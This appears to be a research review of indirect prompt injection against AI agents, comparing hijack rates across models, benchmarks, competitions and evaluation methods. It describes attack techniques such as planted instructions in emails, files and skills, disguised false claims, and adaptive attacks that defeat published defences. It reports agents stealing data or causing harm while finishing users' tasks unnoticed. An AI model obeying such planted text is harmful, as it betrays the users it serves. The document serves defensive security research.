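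In the same review of Operator, its checks stopped 33 of the 50 attacks, and 5 succeeded. When an inattentive simulated user approved everything, 21 succeeded. In those runs, Operator failed to reach the planted text 11 times and ignored it 16 times. The increase of 16 successful attacks is about half the number that the checks had stopped, so many of the stopped attacks would probably have failed anyway.

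When attacks did succeed, the user might not have noticed. In the full-length tests of Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, every run that achieved the attacker's goal also completed the user's task.

### The same success rate for opposite reasons

Liao and colleagues repeated the full-length tests with later Claude models. Their outcome labels show whether each agent read the planted text, accepted it and completed the attack. The last column below gives the share of agents' encounters with the text that led to an attempt. This would also be the expected attack success rate if agents always found the text and completed every attack they attempted.

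| Agent | Tests | Reached the text | Started on the attacker's goal | Completed it | Attack success rate | Expected rate without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 35 | 32 | 25 | 50% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50 | 39 | 30 | 24 | 48% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 44 | 39 | 38 | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same attack success rate, but for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted the planted instructions in 32 of the 35 tests in which it read them, and attacks on it failed mostly because it got lost or made mistakes. Opus 4.6 read the planted instructions in all 50 tests. It recognised the attack in 25 of them and followed only the legitimate instructions, but did everything the attacker wanted in the other 25.

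Opus 4.5 shows what can happen when an agent's skill improves before its resistance to attack. It was about as likely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet to accept the attacker's instructions, but it usually found them and completed all but one of the 39 attacks it started. Incompetence prevented very little, and attacks on it succeeded 83 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6 was less dangerous because it recognised 25 attacks, compared with 3 for Opus 4.5.

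From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, better navigation and execution would have raised attack success from 50 to 91 per cent if nothing else had changed, but better recognition of attacks cancelled the whole increase.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is hard to place in the table because its published outcomes cover only 47 of its 50 tests. Attacks succeeded in 30 tests, and in 10 the agent suddenly stopped for unclear reasons.

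The samples are small, so the rates are imprecise. If the tests were a random selection, 25 successes in 50 would be compatible with a true rate of about 37 to 63 per cent, and 38 in 46 with about 69 to 91 per cent. The fall from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is therefore hard to explain by chance, but the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 could easily be chance.

But Liao and colleagues chose the 50 tests that had worked best against earlier agents. Since no agent had completed a theft through the forum or the file-sharing service, these tests probably involve mostly quick damage. An agent's errors may still protect it more against longer attacks. The labels also rely on what the agents wrote. A run counted as a failure to complete only if the agent explicitly said that it would follow the planted instructions, so an agent that tried without saying so and failed could have been put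 in another category.

The attacks stayed the same as the models changed, which probably favours Opus 4.6, because real attackers could rewrite any message it recognised. A model may also recognise attacks in one test but not in another. A model trained with the Meta-SecAlign method, which did so well on WASP, attempted the attacker's goal in 52 per cent of the same 50 tests and completed it in 32 per cent. All four models in the table come from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may have gained skill and robustness in a different order.

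### Email agents that rarely blunder

An email assistant needs less skill to steal information than a desktop agent does. It usually has one tool for searching the mailbox and another for sending messages, so it doesn't have to navigate menus. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants built from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in four scaffolds. The attacker's emails made false claims about the state of the mailbox, so that a harmful action looked like a necessary repair.

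The attacks aimed to steal private messages, send phishing emails, give the user false information, or tamper with the mailbox. Of the 480 attacks, 353 (74 per cent) succeeded. The researchers then examined the other 127 by hand.

| Why the attack failed | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| The model did not believe the false claim, or did not accept the proposed repair | 48 |
| The model refused, or the agent asked for confirmation | 28 |
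| The agent carried out the attack incompletely or incorrectly | 25 |
| The result did not meet the researchers' definition of success | 14 |
| A tool or permission was missing, or the software failed | 12 |

Incompetence in the strict sense explains 25 failures. In 16, the agents completed only some of the steps, and in 9 they chose the wrong tool or filled in the wrong details. Without these mistakes, the attack success rate would have been 79 per cent instead of 74. The agents completed about 93 per cent of the attacks that they either completed or failed through such mistakes. The figure falls to 87 per cent if every mismatched result, missing tool and software failure also counts as a failed attempt.

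Stealing private messages worked in 77 per cent of tests, slightly more often than tampering with the mailbox. In RedTeamCUA, by contrast, theft was the kind of attack that agents almost never completed. The tools probably explain much of the difference, since an assistant that can search and send with two commands has few chances to make a mistake. The use of newer models may also have contributed.

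Occasional failures gave little protection in practice. Wu and colleagues also tested 63 real email applications and hijacked all of them, averaging fewer than two attempts before the first success.

The same assistants looked much safer against cruder attacks. Four standard kinds of planted text, which simply told the agent to do something else, succeeded in only 5 to 8 per cent of the controlled tests. The goals, models and tools were the same as before, so the assistants must have been able to carry out most of these harmful actions. The crude attacks usually failed because the models ignored blunt instructions from a stranger, but the models were much less likely to ignore well-disguised ones.

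## Are stronger agents easier or harder to hijack? Comparisons between models

If incompetence protects weak agents, attacks should succeed less often against weak models than against strong ones. Researchers saw this pattern in 2024. Most later comparisons, which used newer models, did not find it, and some found a slight tendency the other way. But these later comparisons measured different things, and some gave a weak agent few chances to fail.

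### The first result: stronger models were easier to attack

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack workplace, a travel agency and a bank. It contains 97 user tasks, such as adding a calendar event or paying a bill. Pairing these with attackers' goals from the same setting gives 629 security tests. The attacker's text sits in material that the agent needs for the user's task, so a competent agent will normally read it. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model for this scoring because text that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

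Debenedetti and colleagues tested ten models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, against the same generic attack, a message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. The models that completed more ordinary tasks also tended to carry out more of the attacker's tasks. Researchers call this inverse scaling, where a desirable property gets worse as models improve. The team called the result "potentially unsurprising", because models that were bad at ordinary tasks often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even after accepting it. Even the best model finished no more than 66 per cent of the ordinary tasks.

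This explanation attributes the pattern to differences in how often models complete the attacks they attempt. But AgentDojo records only whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal, so the results don't show how often weak models tried and failed. Stronger models might also have attempted more of the attacks. *Silent Egress* (2026) argues that a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted instructions better, and that a perfectly obedient model would carry them out exactly as written. The paper tested only one small model, so it has no comparison between models to support this argument.

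*More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared small and large versions of three open model families. The researchers put an attack into the last tool response of each of 200 tasks. In all three families, the larger model better resisted attempts to steal the user's information or replace the user's instructions, but was worse at resisting attempts to alter its answer to the user. In the Qwen2.5 family, attempts to alter the answer succeeded 28 per cent of the time against the smaller model and 37 per cent against the larger one. Altering an answer takes very little skill, so incompetence probably doesn't explain the smaller models' lower rates. Xiong and colleagues suggest that these attacks resemble ordinary user instructions, which larger models are better at following.

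### Two public competitions

A fixed attack may happen to suit some models better than others. Gray Swan AI, a security company, avoided this problem by inviting the public to attack many models and adapt their methods as they went. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the company's first large competition for attacking agents. Over a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded.

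Participants could attack as the user or through planted material, and they won by making an agent break any of its rules. The results therefore mix hijacking with misuse by the user. Planted instructions had an average success rate of 27 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for direct attacks.

The organisers replayed successful attacks across the models and plotted the success rates against scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Higher-scoring models tended to be somewhat more robust, but there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly more robust. The models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. Robustness was also only weakly related to release date.

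The second competition used only planted instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates look low partly because they include every attempt, even drafts that participants tested but never submitted for judging.

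Models with higher GPQA scores were slightly harder to attack, with a correlation of −0.31 between score and attack success. With so few models, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30 per cent of the time even if the two were unrelated (p = 0.3).

The design of the contest may explain why inverse scaling did not appear. Each test began partway through a prepared conversation, with the attacker's text in the last material the agent received, so the agent did not have to find it. The agent had a single turn, which could include several tool calls, and the harmful action was similar to its current work. For example, the attacker might want an assistant that was sorting emails to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read. Weak agents had few chances to make mistakes that would stop the attack, so most results probably depended on whether the agent accepted the attacker's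 instructions.

Replays of the successful attacks also suggest that incompetence gave weaker models little protection. The 44 attacks in the replay set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the larger models were more robust. Attacks succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time against Haiku, the smallest, 1.0 per cent against Sonnet and 0.5 per cent against Opus. But part of Opus's advantage came from the concealment rule. When Haiku, Sonnet and Opus took the harmful action, they met the other criteria for a successful attack, mainly concealment, in 42, 37 and 24 per cent of cases. Dividing the success rates by these shares suggests that the models took the harmful action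 in roughly 3.1, 2.7 and 2.1 per cent of attempts. Opus still did best, but its relative advantage was smaller. The comparison is also imperfect because Haiku reasoned step by step before acting and the other two did not.

### Measuring skill and vulnerability in the same environment

A science test score is weak evidence of whether an agent can operate a mailbox. Three sets of tests from 2026 instead measured how well agents did their tasks in the same environment where they faced attacks.

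*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reused AgentDojo's tasks and scoring with ten newer models and delivered the attacker's text in two ways. In the usual way, the agent came across the text in retrieved material. In the other, the user's request left out a necessary detail, the agent asked for it, and the reply contained both the detail and the attacker's instructions. This could happen if the user copied the reply from a document an attacker had altered, or if the agent asked its question in a shared chat channel.

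| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success, text in retrieved material | Attack success, text in the reply to a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 1% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 2% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69% | 11% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64% | 42% | 63% |
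| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 19% | 42% |
| o3 | 44% | 2% | 34% |

When attacks were placed in retrieved material, the five models that were best at ordinary tasks were almost never hijacked, whereas in 2024 more capable models tended to be hijacked more often. However, the AgentDojo benchmark had been public for about two years, and newer models may have trained on similar attacks. The 2024 pattern still held in the Qwen3 family, where the larger model completed more ordinary tasks but also carried out more than twice as many attacks. DeepSeek V3.2 was also a skilled agent but had very little resistance to hijacking.

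The result for o3 is harder to interpret. It had an attack success rate of 2 per cent but completed less than half of its ordinary tasks. Sehwag and colleagues warn that a low attack success rate is "less informative" for models with low task success, because the model may have been unable to carry out the attacks. The last column suggests another explanation for o3. It achieved the same attacker goals 34 per cent of the time when the instructions came in a reply to its own question, so it was capable of carrying out many of these attacks but ignored the instructions when they appeared in retrieved material. The last column includes only tests in which the agent asked a question (between 54 and 81 per cent of them, depending on the model), so the two attack columns don't cover identical sets of tasks.

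*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models that worked through a command line. It combined 40 tasks, such as fixing errors and setting up software, with 56 attacks hidden in places such as files and program output. This produced 26,220 runs under attack without defences. A language model judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions, so the resulting rate is closer to an attempt rate than to an attack success rate. A separate rule-based check looked for concrete results such as stolen files or altered credentials.

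| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, according to the judge | Influenced by the attack | Concrete harm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |

The first three models were equally good at the ordinary tasks, but attacks influenced one of them more than three times as often as another. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of its job and carried them out along with the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94 per cent of the runs under attack.

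Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 than against GPT-5, by about half according to the judge and by about a quarter according to the rule-based check. Nguyen and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers and found that the judge tended to miss successful attacks.

GPT-5-Nano was the least vulnerable model in the table and a fairly weak agent. Llama 3.2 3B was also weak, but the attacks still influenced it. For Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rule-based check found concrete harm only about half as often as the judge found influence, while for GPT-5 the two figures were almost equal. This pattern would fit weak models often accepting the instructions but failing to carry them out properly. The last two columns cannot give an exact completion rate because the two methods sometimes flagged different runs. For GPT-5.4, for example, the rule-based check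 found harm more often than the judge found influence.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of influence in INFUSE, 3.2 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit cut the model's runs short. The limit protected against attack much as incompetence would, but a user with a larger budget would not have had the same protection.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and scaffold on 155 attacks hidden in "skills", which are packages of instructions and files that teach an agent a type of work. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks, 43 per cent, and 42 per cent of attacks on it succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 40 per cent of tasks, but only 15 per cent of attacks on it succeeded. The weakest model, MiniMax-M2.7, completed 17 to 21 per cent of tasks, and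 about 34 per cent of attacks on it succeeded, more than twice the rate for Claude Code.

Jin and colleagues measured task success while the agents were under attack. This is an imperfect measure of capability because an attack can spoil the user's task. On a subset of 60 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 50 per cent of the tasks without an attack and 32 per cent with one.

Some of the differences came from the scaffold. GLM-5.1 completed about the same share of its tasks in Codex (36 per cent) as in Claude Code (37 per cent), but attacks on it succeeded 50 per cent of the time in Codex and 34 per cent in Claude Code. INFUSE also showed a large scaffold effect. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 attacks that had worked in a simple scaffold, using the same models in Claude Code or Codex, only 22 per cent worked again. Some decline was likely because the attacks were chosen for having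 worked before, but a ranking of models in one scaffold may still not hold in another.

### The same model with more time to reason

Many recent models let the user choose a reasoning effort, which controls how much computation the model spends thinking before it acts. More effort often makes an agent more capable, so comparing the same model at different settings is a rough test of what happens when capability rises and everything else, including developer and training, stays the same.

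Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested GPT-6 Astra as the controller of a simulated robot arm. Between low and high reasoning effort, the share of tasks that ended in an unsafe outcome rose from 72 to 94 per cent. But only 11 of the 36 tasks involved planted instructions. In another 17, an ordinary request was dangerous in the circumstances, such as wiping electronic equipment with a wet cloth. In the remaining 8, the user asked for something harmful. Sun and Zhang give percentages, and these are the numbers of unsafe outcomes that match them:

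| Source of the danger | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request in dangerous circumstances | 12 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 16 of 17 |
| Harmful request from the user | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| Planted instructions | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Total | 26 of 36 | 27 of 36 | 33 of 35 |

The whole increase came from the first two rows. The same number of attacks with planted instructions succeeded at low and high effort, so the overall rise is not evidence that better reasoning makes hijacking more common. But 11 tasks are too few to show that reasoning has no effect, because ten successes out of 11 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 59 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

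The agent never refused a task or asked the user to confirm one, so it avoided harm only when it failed at the task. Failure stopped only one or two of the 11 attacks with planted instructions at any level of effort, so extra reasoning could do little to make things worse. Some of those attacks required no skill with the arm. In one, an email persuaded the agent to change a setting that limited how far a joint could turn, and the attack counted as successful as soon as the agent saved the change. In the other two categories, the agent failed more often at low effort, and it completed many of those harmful tasks at high effort.

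OpenAI's earlier research suggests the opposite. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, think for longer while under several kinds of attack. The attacks generally became less successful, and in many cases their success rate approached zero, even though the researchers had not trained the models to resist these particular attacks. In some important cases, however, more reasoning did not help.

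Other researchers have studied when extra reasoning helps. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report that smaller open models can also become more robust by reasoning for longer. But when the intermediate reasoning was exposed, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, and that differences in model size do not account for this. The paper's explanation is that reasoning helps a model apply its safety rules to an attack only if the attack resembles something in its training. GPT-6 Astra showed no sign of recognising the dangers in the robot tests, so it may have had little resistance for extra reasoning to strengthen.

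Tests of whether reasoning makes agents harder to hijack have given mixed results. In the 2025 competition, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and made almost no difference to o3-mini. In the replays from the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded 35 per cent of the time against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30 per cent with it. The benefit may be larger than this five-point difference, because participants designed some of the replayed attacks against the reasoning version and none against the version without reasoning.

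Jia and colleagues found that reasoning lowered compliance in one model and raised it in two others. They also looked at when agents noticed the planted text, and found that noticing it early did not guarantee resistance. Agents discussed the text early in their reasoning in most of the runs that ended in compliance and in nearly half of those that ended in resistance.

### What a comparison of a dozen models can establish

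The correlation of −0.31 in the 2026 competition came from 13 models. If those models were a random sample, it would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.74 and +0.29. With 13 models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.55 in either direction would have been statistically significant. A correlation of −0.31 would need about 40 models to be significant. The result is good evidence against a strong tendency for more capable models to be easier to hijack in that contest, but it is compatible with a weak tendency in that direction or a fairly strong one in the other.

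INFUSE has a similar limitation. Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.28 between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their plot shows 16 models and leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the strongest. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.68 to +0.25.

Even these wide ranges understate the uncertainty, because the models are not independent. Three of the 13 in the competition came from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and two from Amazon, and models from the same company tend to share training methods. If a company with capable models also invests heavily in security training, capability and robustness will rise together across the sample even if neither causes the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini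 and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

Release dates create a similar problem. Newer models are usually more capable, but their developers have also seen more attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the competition's successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But nobody in the competition had designed attacks for Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison favours it. Comparing successive models from one developer removes some of these differences, but the trend may not be steady. In RedTeamCUA, attacks succeeded more often on successive Claude models at first, then less often.

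The choice of models and attacks can also change the sign of the correlation between capability and attack success. When a comparison includes many weak models and attacks too long for them to finish, more capable models look easier to hijack. This effect disappears when the comparison includes only strong models or one-step attacks. This may be part of why AgentDojo in 2024 and the competition in 2026 had different results.

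The usual measures of capability, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, are also limited because they test whether a model can answer difficult questions rather than operate software. Dziemian and colleagues took their GPQA scores from outside sources, mainly the research organisation Epoch AI, while the competition switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. The scores may therefore have been measured under different conditions from the attacks.

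Nguyen and colleagues' INFUSE results for 18 models make it possible to measure capability by agents' performance on ordinary tasks instead of by a knowledge test. Agents that passed more of the automatic tests for these tasks were about as likely as the others to be influenced by planted instructions (correlation about +0.03), but more likely to cause concrete harm under attack (about +0.53, p = 0.02). This is what one would expect if incompetence protected the weaker agents.

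This pattern depends partly on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was both highly skilled and the most vulnerable model. Without it, the second correlation falls to about +0.44 and is no longer statistically significant. The models also did not all face the same attacks. Still, the same runs can suggest that capability makes no difference if researchers count influence, or that it makes an agent more dangerous if they count harm.

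## Errors in measuring attack success

Whether a test counts influence or harm is one of several choices that can change its result. A faulty test can wrongly make an agent seem incompetent, or it can hide real incompetence by recording a botched attack as a success.

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to send a colleague a summary of the latest messages, and one of those messages contains a stranger's request for next week's calendar. Researchers could count the attack as successful if the assistant used its tool for sending email, if it acted on the stranger's request, or only if the stranger received the right calendar.

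| What the agent did | Used the sending tool | Acted on the request | Achieved the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the colleague a full summary and ignored the request | Yes | No | No |
| Never opened the stranger's message and sent an incomplete summary | Yes | No | No |
| Sent the stranger last week's calendar | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sent the stranger next week's calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes |

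If researchers score by tool use, all four runs look like successful attacks. They can identify the agent that sent the wrong week by comparing the last two columns. But no column distinguishes the agent that ignored the request from the one that never saw it, so researchers also need to record whether the agent read the planted text.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as acting on the request. In INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues did not count an attack as successful if the agent just noticed or quoted the planted text.

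### An audit of a faulty test

Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited an existing prompt injection test and found that most of its attacks never took place. The test software inserted each planted text only if the description of its location matched one of four exact phrases. Otherwise it inserted nothing and gave no warning. As a result, 39 of the 43 planted texts never reached the agent, but the software still counted those runs as attacks. The agent saw only the default files and emails, which Shaw says amounted to one crude attack repeated dozens of times.

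The software also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use. Many ordinary tasks needed the same tools, so an agent could ignore the attacker, do its job and still count as hijacked. Shaw's corrected version also checks how the agent used the tool, for example where it sent an email. On the same 258 recorded runs, the attack success rate was 21.7 per cent under the old rule and 1.2 per cent under the new one. Only 3 attacks had succeeded, and the old rule had counted 53 failed attacks as successes.

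Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had an attack success rate of 62.8 per cent in the original test and zero in the corrected one. Incompetence doesn't explain the zero rate, because the model opened the material containing the planted text in 41 of the 43 tests and completed the user's task in 72 per cent of them. However, Shaw counted a task as complete if the agent used all the required tools, without checking how it used them, so the 72 per cent may overstate the model's skill.

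Some of the original 62.8 per cent may have been real hijackings. The two tests used different attacks as well as different scoring, and the original software saved only percentages, so nobody can check. Shaw concludes only that a valid test does not confirm the reported vulnerability, and warns that a cruder or better-tailored attack might still work on the model.

The audit is also small. Shaw worked alone, examined one existing test, and used 43 fixed attacks and five tools. If all 43 attacks fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 8 per cent. The audit shows that such errors can badly distort results, but not how common they are.

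Other researchers have found similar faults in their own materials or in tests they borrowed. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, used GPT-4 to write attackers' instructions and found that about 30 per cent lacked a detail that the tool required, such as the currency for a sale of Bitcoin. An agent would have had to stop and ask for the detail, so the attack would have failed for a reason unrelated to the agent's resistance. The researchers added the missing details before testing. CAISI fixed bugs in AgentDojo's standard tests when adapting them for its own evaluation.

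### Agents that cannot act

Shaw gave models ten trivial tasks to check whether they could use tools at all. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten because it wrote ordinary text instead of properly formatted tool calls. Such a model would have a very low attack success rate even if it tried to follow planted instructions, so Shaw records its security as "unmeasurable rather than secure".

Gemma 4 12B made valid tool calls in all ten of Shaw's tasks, which overturned an earlier report's finding that a "capability barrier" prevented it from using tools. The report had used that barrier to explain why Gemma failed every ordinary task in the original test. But those tasks all shared one small set of files, emails and database records, which often didn't contain what the user asked for.

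An agent that passes ten trivial tasks may still be unable to carry out a multi-step theft. Excluding agents that fail these tasks is also a problem for anyone studying security through incompetence, because those are the agents that incompetence protects most.

Zhan and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting attack success rates both for all outputs and for valid outputs only. They tested 30 agents on 1,054 combinations of user task and attack, and classed an output as invalid if it broke the required format, repeated the user's tool call or had no real content.

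| Model | Valid outputs under attack | Attack success, all outputs | Attack success, valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 24.1% | 21.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 23.3% | 23.6% |

When all outputs were counted, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Qwen 7B than against GPT-4, but when Qwen 7B produced a valid output, they succeeded almost four times as often. The difference between Qwen 7B's two rates roughly indicates how much its invalid outputs protected it. Llama 2 13B produced only about 18 valid outputs, too few for a reliable rate.

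Invalid outputs do not always show that a model lacks capability. Zhan and colleagues interpret them that way, and more capable models did generally produce fewer. But when the retrieved material was harmless, all of Llama 2 13B's outputs and 82 per cent of Qwen 7B's were valid, so the attacks themselves seem to have disrupted the format. Some invalid outputs could also have been refusals in the wrong form. Results also varied with the prompt. Counting both valid and invalid outputs, attack success against Llama 2 13B rose from 0.9 to 10.2 per cent with a shorter prompt.

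An agent that starts an attack but doesn't finish it may have refused rather than failed. In one of Zhan and colleagues' examples, Claude 2 followed the attacker's instruction to retrieve the user's payment details, then declined to email the details. Measuring incompetence as the attempt rate minus the attack success rate would include this late refusal.

In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) put technical failures in a separate category. They tested 15 combinations of model and scaffold on 263 risky skills from public marketplaces. They counted an attack as successful if the agent attempted the dangerous action, even if the test environment blocked it, so their attack success rate is close to an attempt rate. Technical failures made up between 0 and 8.75 per cent of runs, depending on the combination.

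Even a failure rate that low can change a close ranking. In the Codex scaffold, GLM 5.1 attempted the dangerous action in 18.6 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 19.4 per cent. But GLM 5.1 had the highest rate of technical failure, 8.75 per cent, and GPT-5.4 had none. Excluding the failed runs raises GLM 5.1's rate to 20.4 per cent, which makes GPT-5.4 look safer instead. Neither ranking is reliable, because the difference is only a few runs either way and Liu and colleagues ran each test once.

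A run can also go wrong long before the agent can use the ability that researchers want to test. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints to detect this in long cybersecurity tasks that did not involve prompt injection. In one task, the agent had to find a piece of information, complete other steps and then use the information again. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing the information, but in many of its failed runs it had never found it.

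Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the agent a hint about the services it was searching. The agent found the information in 95.4 per cent of runs with the hint, compared with 65.5 per cent with an equally long message that gave no useful guidance. When they repeated the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the hint made the agent less likely to find the information, and finding it no longer reliably predicted success. The main cause of failure had changed between generations, so researchers cannot assume that a new model fails for the same reasons as an old one.

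For an email assistant, the equivalent checkpoint is opening the stranger's message.

### One try or many, fixed attacks or tailored ones

Most tests run each attack only once. In an evaluation published in January 2025, CAISI tested an agent based on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate for attacks with five different goals averaged 57 per cent with one try and 80 per cent with 25. If each try had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the rate would have risen close to 100 per cent, so some attacks must have had little chance however often CAISI repeated them.

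The average also combined very different goals. Attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, but they rarely got it to complete the much longer task of stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand.

Researchers can also label a single case more reliably by repeating the test. Jia and colleagues found that when agents reasoned before acting, a second run of the same test gave a different result from the first up to 35 per cent of the time. On three of AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, researchers testing Qwen3-8B with reasoning would need 3 to 11 runs per test for the majority verdict to be right 90 per cent of the time.

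In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the attack to the particular model or defence, often over many tries, rather than just repeating it. The strongest standard attack in CAISI's evaluation succeeded 11 per cent of the time in AgentDojo's simulated office. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for the same model, and the strongest succeeded 81 per cent of the time on user tasks not used during development. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

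The jump to 81 per cent suggests that the agent could already carry out most of the attackers' goals. The standard attack had a low success rate mainly because the agent did not accept its instructions, and better-designed text overcame this resistance. An adaptive attack can therefore help to show whether an agent is unwilling or unable to carry out an attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. When the researchers used adaptive attacks, which they adjusted with automated methods or human effort, the success rate was above 90 per cent for most of them.

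Two of these defences were meant to keep the model's attention on the user's task, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against them, but an automated search that kept revising the attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The agents' inability to carry out the attacks can explain very little of the low rate, since they carried out nearly all of them once the wording had been revised.

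Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power. Their results show that someone can break these defences, but not how many real attackers would spend enough to do it. A defence that only makes attacks more expensive could still prevent some of them.

### Thousands of copies of the same attack

Developers often use red teams, people or software that attack a system to find its weaknesses, and then train the model to resist the attacks that worked. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a collection of thousands of successful attacks can consist largely of variations on a few techniques, so even a large collection may not be a thorough test.

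A study by He and colleagues compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. They tested both copies with three kinds of attack that were not used in training. The most successful kind worked 47.5 per cent of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5 per cent of the time against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

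Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that these rates represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. The researchers had chosen these tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The difference of 8 tasks could be due to chance, although the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the other three comparisons.

He and colleagues think repetition is part of the explanation. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can reuse the trick with different wording. They sorted the attacks by technique and measured how well each tool's collection, as it grew, covered the techniques in a separate set of attacks. For both tools, coverage stopped improving early, while the number of successful attacks kept rising.

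The experiment also shows that a model can resist every attack in a fixed set and still be vulnerable to others. The other model He and colleagues used was Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted all 43 attacks in Shaw's corrected test. Before any extra training, each tool hijacked it at least once on about a quarter of the practice tasks.

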